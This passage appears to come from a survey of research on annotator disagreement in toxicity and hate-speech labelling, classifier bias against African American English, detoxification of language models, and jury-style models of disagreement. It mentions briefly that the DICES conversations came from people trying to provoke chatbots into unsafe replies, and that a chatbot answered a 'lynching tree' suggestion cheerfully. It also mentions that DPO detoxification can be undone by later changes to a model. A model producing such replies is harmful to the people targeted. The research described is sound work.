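A cleaner test would tell annotators the author's identity and let them decide how it affects the label. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, did roughly this with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted groups use among themselves with affection or pride. They collected 100 posts each for the n-word, the b-word and a homophobic slur. Black, female and LGBTQ annotators judged the posts containing the slur aimed at their own group. For each post, they answered whether a moderation model should report it as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

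Agreement was low even when annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to their own group. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17 for the n-word and the homophobic slur and 0.20 for the b-word. Annotators agreed somewhat more on whether the word was derogatory, but alpha never exceeded 0.33.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators interpreted a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Interviews also revealed different standards. One trans interviewee did not feel entitled to use the homophobic slur because they thought gay men had reclaimed it but trans people had not. The study shows that both causes contribute to disagreement, but it cannot show how much each does.

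The researchers recruited only 21 annotators, through organisations for people who work in AI. Alpha, like kappa, can also be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. For posts by outsiders that contained the n-word, alpha was −0.06, but this may be because most annotators wanted most of the posts reported.

Perspective scores text without information about who wrote it, and its scores matched annotators' judgments better under some assumptions about the author than others. Chance and colleagues compared its score for identity attacks with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 if the author was assumed to be an outsider and 0.42 if the author was assumed to be Black. A Black user who writes the word to friends therefore gets a score closer to what annotators would give an outsider. For the homophobic slur, the gap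 was about 0.30 under either assumption. One of the largest gaps was for a remark about smoking that used the word as British slang for cigarettes.

Annotators from the targeted group may still notice things that outsiders miss. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Because the direction of the difference varies, a developer cannot correct outsiders' labels by raising or lowering them all.

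Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, matched annotators to texts more strictly. Three native speakers of Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic, all born and living in the relevant country, labelled each of 6,731 YouTube comments for sexism. They still disagreed on some comments, and unfamiliar dialect is an unlikely reason. The paper suggests that people differ on comments such as religious advice about women's dress. Strict matching still mattered. In a pilot that required only residence in the country, some participants' labels diverged markedly from everyone else's.

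### Beliefs about racism, free speech and swearing

*The Risk of Racial Bias* inferred what annotators were thinking from their labels. Two years later, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked annotators about their beliefs. In the larger of two studies, 641 American workers rated 15 posts: five anti-Black, five in AAE and five vulgar. The anti-Black posts contained no swearing ("I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). The AAE posts contained neither racism nor swearing, and the vulgar posts contained swearing about harmless subjects such as mosquito bites. Workers then answered questionnaires about their politics and beliefs. The table shows how their answers correlated with their ratings; a dash means the researchers found no significant or nearly significant link.

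| Annotator's views | Rated anti-Black posts racist | Rated AAE posts racist | Rated vulgar posts offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies racism or resents minorities | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Would leave offensive speech unrestricted | −0.47 | – | – |
| Believes hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Holds traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

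Based on the squared correlations, scores on the scale of racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation for AAE posts. The paper's abstract mentions both findings in the same sentence, which makes the AAE result sound much stronger than it was.

In the other study, a smaller group of 173 annotators rated 571 posts. Conservatives were clearly more likely to find AAE posts racist or offensive, but these posts could also contain swearing and slurs, so the result may partly reflect a dislike of vulgar language. The first study avoided this problem by keeping the types of post separate, but it used only five posts of each type, which limits how far its results generalize.

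Annotators' race affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale). The two groups did not differ significantly on the AAE posts, which surprised the researchers. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore help AAE speakers less than one would expect from the 2019 paper.

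The ratings of anti-Black posts are good evidence that annotators applied different standards. They could understand the remark about doctors without knowing a dialect, yet their ratings of it varied with their views on race. Different standards could also explain the ratings of vulgar posts. The evidence is weaker for AAE posts, because someone who misread the dialect could have given the same rating as someone who disapproved of it.

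Conservatives are sometimes more likely to label posts as hate speech. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had 34 Mechanical Turk workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Workers further to the right were slightly more likely to choose "hate speech" (a correlation of about 0.14). The study's definition of hate speech included false statements that damage someone's reputation, and partisans disagree about which accusations against politicians are false. This may explain why the result differs from those of 2021.

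The political result is fragile, though, because only three of the workers were Republicans and only six called themselves conservative or very conservative. The researchers ran their tests on about 3,000 individual ratings, and one unusually strict conservative could have produced much of the effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are not "demographically neutral", but they recommend majority voting to reduce individual bias and used it to produce their reference labels.

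### Chatbot safety judged by 104 people

Most datasets have three to five annotators per text, which is too few to compare groups on any single item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far more to judge conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For 350 of these conversations, the researchers hired 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups. They removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" was enough to label a conversation unsafe, so "unsafe" here is a broader category than toxicity.

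An in-house expert had also labelled each conversation, and the crowd's majority label differed from the expert's in 34% of cases. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. Since the company's experts write the rating guidelines, they may have been applying a stricter rule that the crowd had never learned. We can't tell from this comparison whose label was better.

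Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Of the 25 white raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Some raters may not have connected the phrase with the murder of Black Americans, while others may have done so and still thought the reply was harmless. The DICES dataset doesn't include raters' reasons, so it can't explain the gap between the groups.

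Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone once they held other traits constant. Combinations of traits mattered more. East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem. The East Asian group had only 24 raters, men and women combined, so the exact figure for East Asian women is uncertain.

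The way the team removed unreliable raters may also have hidden some real disagreement. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. Staff checked each case by hand before excluding anyone, but a sincere rater with rare opinions could look much like a careless one.

### How well a group predicts a person

One important objection to explaining labels by demographics is that a person's group is a poor guide to how that person will label a text. Inferring individual behaviour from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested the objection in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. Their basic model learned to predict each annotator's labels from that annotator's earlier ones. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or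 sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to these groups at random.

The real groups did no better than the random ones. For men, F1 (averaged over toxic and non-toxic labels) was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the figures were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was significant.

The test made it hard for demographic information to improve predictions, because the basic model already had about 20 labels from each person. If a woman's past labels show that she tolerates swearing, knowing her gender adds little. The study also did not test race or politics, and most of the comments were not about the groups studied. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the texts are about those groups.

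The DICES data also suggest that raters differ a great deal, but that the usual demographic categories capture only part of the difference. A statistical model based only on which rater judged which conversation accounted for 59% of the variation in safety ratings. When Homan and colleagues added demographics and the phase of data collection, it accounted for 60%.

*Who and What?* (2026) compared many annotator traits and found that only two predicted toxicity ratings in every split of its data: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the post being rated, and whether they thought it should be removed. This supports the objection only weakly, because wanting a post removed is close to calling it toxic.

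By contrast, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined texts that split annotators into opposing camps, and found that ethnicity and gender consistently accounted for part of the split. This can be true even though predictions for individuals are weak. In the lynching example, someone who guessed "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every white rater would be right about 32 of the 48 raters, compared with 25 for someone who guessed "unsafe" every time. Even a gap of 34 percentage points, in an example chosen because it was striking, leaves a third of the guesses wrong, though it is large enough to change the majority label.

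### Why more annotators from the same pool do not help

Suppose that a dataset's creators had shown the lynching conversation only to people like the 25 white raters, 36% of whom called it unsafe. With *n* raters, the share who say "unsafe" will typically miss the pool's true share *p* by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 0.36, the standard error is 28 percentage points for three raters and 5 points for a hundred. But among all 104 DICES raters the share was 59%, 23 points higher than in the white group. That difference does not depend on *n*, so increasing the number of white raters from three to a hundred would not reduce it.

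Majority voting makes the problem worse for people outside the pool. A panel of three annotators from this pool would label the conversation unsafe about 30% of the time, but a panel of 25 would do so only about 7% of the time.

Recruiting through the same channels tends to bring in the same kinds of annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that people who do not speak African American English are overrepresented on Mechanical Turk. It also cites evidence that experts and crowd workers show similar biases when they label hate speech. Replacing crowd workers with experts may therefore not reduce the bias.

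Dataset creators can recruit from several groups, as the DICES team did, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each group's ratings. If they weight white and Black raters equally, 53% of the weighted ratings call the lynching conversation unsafe, and the majority label is "unsafe". If they instead weight the two groups by their shares of the 641 workers in *Annotators with Attitudes*, who were 85% white and 13% Black, the figure drops to about 40% and the label changes.

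## Making language models less toxic, and what the automatic score missed

Detoxification means changing a language model's training data, its weights or the way it picks words so that it produces less toxic text. Models learn from web pages, which contain insults and slurs, and they can produce similar language even when the user has written nothing rude. To test a method, researchers have to judge many thousands of outputs, more than they can usually pay people to read, so most have relied on a classifier such as Perspective. Any bias in the classifier's labels can therefore affect what language models write.

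### Testing a model with unfinished sentences

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known test, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, for about 100,000 prompts in total. A model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and Perspective scores every continuation.

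Researchers then calculate two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they look much higher than the rate of toxic text a user would see. If each continuation had a 2.6% chance of scoring 0.5 or more, 48% of prompts (1 − 0.974²⁵) would produce at least one that did.

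OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts and 88% on toxic ones. The much larger GPT-3 had almost the same results (50% and 87%). These figures are now of historical interest because they describe models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, and because Pozzobon's team later found that newer versions of Perspective gave the same prompts lower scores.

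Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective against their own judgments. They agreed with it on 88% of a sample of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. Jigsaw had trained Perspective on comments by people, so text from a model was outside its intended use.

### Four ways to change what a model writes

A developer can filter toxic text out of a model's training data. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used Perspective to score C4, a large collection of web pages, removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained new models on what was left. Their strictest threshold, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents.

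Further training takes less computation than training a new model because it starts from an existing one. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents that Perspective had rated non-toxic, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. When they used toxic documents instead, the probability rose to 77%.

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and steer it during decoding, when it picks each word. The simplest is a word filter, which sets the probability of listed swearwords to zero. This only lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability to 43%, which suggests that most of the toxic continuations didn't depend on the listed words. A developer can also generate several continuations and keep the one that a classifier rates least toxic. PPLM uses a small classifier of the model's internal state to adjust that state toward less toxic text.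 It lowered the probability to 17% but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a scoring program gives it a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward responses become more likely. If the scoring program is a toxicity classifier, a response with a toxicity score of 0.1 might earn a reward of 0.9. Developers can instead show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The rewards can then reflect helpfulness as well as toxicity, but they also depend on the standards of the people who chose.

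Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this kind of training teaches a model to bypass its ability to write toxic text without removing it, so later changes to the model can bring the toxicity back.

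### How DExperts steers each word

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer a model with two helper models. They fine-tuned one, the expert, on Civil Comments posts that no annotator had called toxic. They fine-tuned the other, the anti-expert, on posts that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. Before each word, all three models score every candidate, and the system computes new probabilities:

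softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z stands for the main model's scores, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's. α controls the strength of the steering, and Liu and colleagues set it to 2. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

One of their examples is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", which could continue with "her" or "his", as in "his coat". The scores in this table are invented, and all other words are ignored.

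| Next word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | z + 2(z⁺ − z⁻) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 73% | 12% |
| his | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% | 88% |

The anti-expert rates "her" higher than the expert does, so the formula lowers that word's score by 2. A word filter could not have made this change, because neither word is offensive. The expert is useful because it writes in the same comment style as the anti-expert, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of that style and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity.

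On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 52% to 13%. Crowd workers saw a smaller difference when they compared pairs of continuations, judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. Both results can be right, because the automatic measure took the worst of 25 continuations, while the workers saw randomly drawn ones, most of which were probably harmless from either model. The human comparison is closer to what a user would notice.

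Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's scores, but its helper models were trained on human labels. Those labels came from Jigsaw's annotation scheme, so DExperts still relied on the same definition of toxicity as the scores used to grade it.

Later tests found DExperts less effective. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), it lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 64% to 56%. That study used harder prompts and settings that made the model's word choices nearly deterministic, which may explain part of the difference from earlier results. *UniDetox* (2025) also found that DExperts' results varied considerably from one model to another.

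### What people thought of the texts still flagged

Welbl and colleagues combined their strictest training filter with a filter on the model's output. The output filter used a separate classifier, so that the same tool would not both filter and score the text. Toxicity probability fell from 44% to 1% on non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% on toxic ones.

The researchers then asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, in a sample with more high-scoring texts than a random one would contain. The ratings confirmed that detoxification had worked, and mostly ranked the methods in the same order as Perspective. But among continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75, most of those from the strongly detoxified models were false positives. Among the texts from the strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

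Filtering also raised the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. With the strictest filter, the loss rose to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Raters still noticed little change in the grammar or clarity of the output.

The loss also rose more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models predicted the sentences about women less well than those about men. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English.

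The automatic score was also misleading for AAE. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective found at least one toxic continuation for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of white-aligned prompts, even after filtering. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who trusted Perspective would have kept trying to fix a difference that human raters did not find.

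A small increase in loss doesn't rule out serious bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter lets through at least a share ε of every kind of text, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε) / *n*, where *n* is the text's length in tokens. If a filter blocked three quarters of all texts about women, the loss on 100-token texts would rise by at most ln(4) / 100, or 0.014, compared with the unfiltered model's loss of about 2.4 on ordinary web text.

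### What detoxification did to minority dialects

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether this damage was specific to filtering. They detoxified GPT-2 with four methods: further training, PPLM, output filtering and GeDi, which steers decoding with a second, smaller model. Their test texts included tweets that mentioned minority identities, and pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in white-aligned English.

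The researchers measured perplexity, which is calculated from loss and is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Higher values are worse. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high for AAE as for white-aligned English, and GeDi at high strength raised that ratio to about 400. That was an extreme setting, but the gap grew with the strength of every method for which they measured perplexity.

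Crowd workers then compared continuations from the original and detoxified models for 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the detoxified models wrote worse continuations for AAE prompts and were especially likely to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in AAE as when it was white-aligned.

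Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the training labels, because both AAE and the names of minority groups appear too often among texts labelled toxic. Part of the general rise in perplexity probably comes from training the methods on forum comments and testing them on tweets. That difference alone would not explain why perplexity rose more for text by or about minorities.

### How a flawed classifier leads to both problems

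As a model becomes less toxic, a larger share of a classifier's flags are wrong, even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 3% of harmless ones, and a model writes 1,000 texts, 100 of them toxic. The classifier flags 90 toxic texts and 27 harmless ones, so 23% of its flags are wrong. If detoxification cuts the number of toxic texts to 10 in 1,000, the classifier flags 9 toxic texts and about 30 harmless ones, so 77% of its flags are wrong.

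Removing the 30 harmless texts will lower the score more than removing the 9 toxic ones. Many of those harmless texts may contain the word "gay" or expressions from AAE, so the model can improve its score by avoiding both. A training filter causes this avoidance by deleting such text before the model can learn from it, further training on other text by making the model forget it, and steering by lowering the probability of the words.

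Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the automatic score further would reduce toxicity as people judge it, and warned that doing so might only worsen the side effects. They did not consider the trade-off inevitable, since a less biased classifier could reduce it.

### Why some toxic training text can help

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity. Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier from their model's internal state, and its F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after strict filtering. Li and colleagues asked whether it would work better to leave toxic text in the training data and detoxify the model later.

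They trained small models of one billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. To steer a trained model, they looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated toxic from harmless text, then shifted 30 of its components away from the toxic pattern as it generated text.

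The table shows average Perspective scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless texts about 13 demographic groups. Loss is the drop in each model's general ability.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean data, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
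| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean data, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without detoxification, the 4chan model was more toxic, as one would expect. With weak steering it was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and it lost less general ability. The comparison at higher strengths is less clear, because the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO also worked much better on the 4chan model, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to steering. (The preference data for DPO came from AI feedback, not human choices.)

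Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on little toxic text mixes up toxicity with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. They tested the idea on a tiny model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. The rarer a pattern was in the training data, the more its representation overlapped with another pattern's. In the larger models, training on 4chan data raised the accuracy of detecting toxicity from a component's activity by about one percentage point on average.

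This is good evidence that filtering can be counterproductive, but it doesn't establish how much toxic text a large model should be trained on. With steering, toxicity began to rise again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share by experiment. 4chan also differs from C4 in style and subject, so toxicity may not be the only cause of the results. Perspective scored all the output, and the 4chan models could have learned coded insults that it misses. Releasing such a model also carries a risk, because anyone who can download it can switch off the steering and use the more toxic version.

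### Methods and measures in 2026

Developers now combine several of these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and other unsafe content from the training text, then training a separate copy of the model for safety with worked examples and reinforcement learning. The final model learned from both this copy and another trained for general ability. Filtering practices vary widely. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 papers and technical reports on language models and identified eight filtering strategies.

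Academic papers on detoxification more often test base models, which have had no safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias chose base models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, because such models are more likely to write toxic text. Their method, TIDE, changes the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model without changing the prompt's words. It makes 8 or 16 small random changes to these numbers, generates a continuation after each change and scores each continuation with Perspective. It then moves the numbers in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process until the score drops below 0.5.

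In a test of GPT-2 Large on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations per prompt, TIDE lowered the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 63.9% to 0.3%. A result near zero was almost guaranteed, because the method keeps going until Perspective's score falls below the same threshold used to count a continuation as toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias defend the threshold by citing the 88% agreement with human judgment that Gehman and colleagues reported, but that figure was for web documents. Agreement was 80% for GPT-2's own text.

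They also rescored the output with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's competition data. On GPT-2, TIDE's average maximum toxicity under Perspective was 0.156, against 0.209 for a rival method with similar fluency. Under Detoxify, most of that gap disappeared (0.114 against 0.121), but on Qwen3 it remained large (0.091 against 0.237). The improvement therefore didn't come only from exploiting Perspective's quirks, but both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's labels and may miss the same kinds of toxicity.

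Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic training text instead of deleting it. A language model rephrases each hateful passage, while a smaller model trained on hate speech shows it which words to avoid, much like the anti-expert in DExperts. The system generates several rewrites and picks one by combining its Detoxify score with its closeness in meaning to the original. After further training on the rewrites, the toxicity probability of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, fell from 54% to 18%. (The abstract gives a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 was the score of the best earlier methods.)

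Detoxify also scored the finished models, so the circularity problem arises again. A simpler version that kept the first rewrite instead of using Detoxify to choose one still reached 26%, so most of the improvement did not depend on that choice. More concerning, the variety of word pairs in the model's output fell by about half. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make text repetitive and formulaic, and that they relied mainly on automatic measures of quality.

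Much other work from 2026 relies on the same tools. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses Perspective to measure toxicity, *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses Detoxify, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) tests its method on about 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. By contrast, *TriEval* (2026) replaces Perspective with a language model as judge because Perspective's scores can change between versions. A language model judge gives repeatable results only if researchers keep both the model and its instructions fixed.

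## Models that predict disagreement instead of one answer

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from labels that merged several people's answers. A model trained on majority votes cannot learn who was outvoted, and a developer who wants to give those people more weight has to collect new labels. Some researchers now train models on the separate answers to predict how people would split over a new comment.

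### Scoring a classifier against individuals

Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. A classifier that flags the comment is scored as correct against the majority label, even though four annotators disagreed. Scoring the classifier against all ten answers would show this disagreement, but some of those answers may be mistakes the annotators would correct.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a way to remove the slips first. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would choose most often if they labelled the same comment many times without remembering earlier answers. If someone departs from their primary label with probability *p* each time, two of their answers will differ whenever exactly one of them is a departure:

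*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the rate at which people contradict themselves, which researchers can measure if a dataset contains repeated labels. Civil Comments has about 100,000 of them. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so *p* is about 0.18.

The next step is to correct the split between annotators. If *q* is the true share whose primary label is "toxic", the observed share *s* should be *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. Solving for *q* gives

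*q* = (*s* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

For the comment that six of ten people called toxic, *q* is about 0.65. The correction always moves the split toward the majority, and it removes the minority if its share is smaller than *p*. The researchers then draw ten new labels per comment from the corrected split and grade the classifier against all of them.

They tested a classifier built to a popular design from Jigsaw's competition, and an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer.

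| Classifier and labels | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real classifier, individuals' labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle, majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Oracle, individuals' labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop from 0.95 to 0.73, but the first score is for the best published model, graded against majority labels, and the second is for the oracle, graded against individuals' labels. The drop from 0.973 to 0.726 is the fairer comparison because both scores are for the same classifier.

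The oracle's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could reach, since no single answer to a comment can match more people's judgments than the majority's answer does. Gordon and colleagues say the same of the oracle's other scores, but that isn't strictly true. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1, and even the real classifier slightly beat the oracle's recall. An AUC above 0.73 is also possible, because the oracle only answers yes or no. A model that scored each comment by the share of people who would object could rank comments better.

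The loss depends on the task. The oracle's accuracy against individuals was 99.7% for choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word, 91% for recognising objects in pictures, and 63% for judging whether articles were credible. The figure for toxicity is uncertain. A second way of estimating *p*, which needs no repeated labels, put the oracle's AUC at 0.81. The researchers also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which the same person had labelled a comment at least three times. The correction moved the oracle's accuracy only 27% of the way toward the value calculated from people's most frequent answers, so some noise probably remained.

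### How jury learning reaches a verdict

If no single answer can satisfy everyone, someone has to choose whose answer counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets whoever runs a classifier make this choice openly. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most of the 17,280 annotators rated about 20 comments, and all reported traits such as gender, race, age and politics.

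The system works like a film recommendation service, which predicts a viewer's opinion of a film from the ratings of that viewer and similar people. A language model turns the comment into a list of numbers. A neural network combines this list with others that represent the individual annotator and the groups that annotator belongs to, and predicts the annotator's rating. Unlike most film services, the system has to work for comments that nobody has rated yet.

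The user then specifies the make-up of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system randomly picks annotators who match, predicts their ratings and takes the mean. It repeats this for 100 juries with the same make-up, and the verdict is the median of their means. In the study, a verdict of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic.

Consider the comment "She's good at her job, for a woman." Suppose the system predicts an average rating of 1.4 from women and 0.7 from men. (These numbers are invented.)

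| | Average predicted rating | Seats on jury A | Seats on jury B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.4 | 3 | 6 |
| Men | 0.7 | 9 | 6 |
| Mean rating of the jury | | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Verdict | | Not toxic | Toxic |

The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In this example, that change is replacing three men on jury A with women, which produces jury B.

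Another jury with the same make-up could reach a different verdict in either case. If individuals typically differ from their group's average by 0.8 points, about 29 in 100 juries with jury A's make-up would call the comment toxic, compared with about 59 in 100 with jury B's. The system shows users this spread, which an ordinary classifier would not show.

The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as who sits on the jury. Taking the mean gives strong reactions extra weight. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the mean is 1 and the verdict is "toxic", although three quarters of the jury saw nothing wrong. The researchers also describe a version that takes a majority vote, which would find the same comment not toxic.

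### How often the verdicts changed

On comments not used in training, the system's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels. A version given annotators' traits but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual annotators.

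The researchers then asked moderators of online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform. On average, the 16 juries that they analysed gave non-white people 2.9 times the share they had among the dataset's annotators, and non-binary people 31.5 times. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments had targeted.

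The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's for 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed more often on these comments (46% of the time) than on the rest (37%).

The moderators' choices may not account for all of the 13.6%. The standard classifier was a different and less accurate model, so some labels might have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's own mix of people. Running such a jury would have separated the two effects. The study also didn't test whether the communities concerned would prefer the new verdicts.

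### One output per annotator

A simpler design needs no information about annotators except which labels each one gave. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. The researchers fine-tuned one language model with 18 separate final layers, each of which learned to predict one person's labels. These layers shared the rest of the model, which learned from everyone's labels.

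A majority vote of the 18 predictions gave a single answer, with an F1 of 59.5 against the real majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on those labels. The improvement depended on sharing layers. Eighteen entirely separate models reached only 53.5 and took seven times as long to train.

The researchers suggest that majority labels are inconsistent when different people label similar posts, while each person's labels are more consistent. This would explain how a model can predict majority labels better without being trained on them. But the gain was small, and the model could be badly wrong. Every annotator who saw "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labeled it hate speech, but the model predicted that label in only 8 of its 18 outputs.

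The spread of the outputs also shows when to distrust the model. Their variance, which is 0.25 for an even split, averaged 0.17 when the majority prediction was wrong and 0.05 when it was right. The variance matched the annotators' disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did.

This design works best with a small, stable team of annotators. A developer could give more weight to particular annotators' outputs, but couldn't select a jury by personal traits without collecting data on those traits.

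### Competitions in predicting soft labels

Soft-label training keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer but not their identities. Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions for research teams, has tested how well models predict these shares. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition, which used four datasets on hate speech, sexism, abuse and offensive language. All annotators agreed on 86% of items in a dataset of conversations with chatbots, but on only 42% in a dataset of tweets chosen partly because people were likely to disagree about them.

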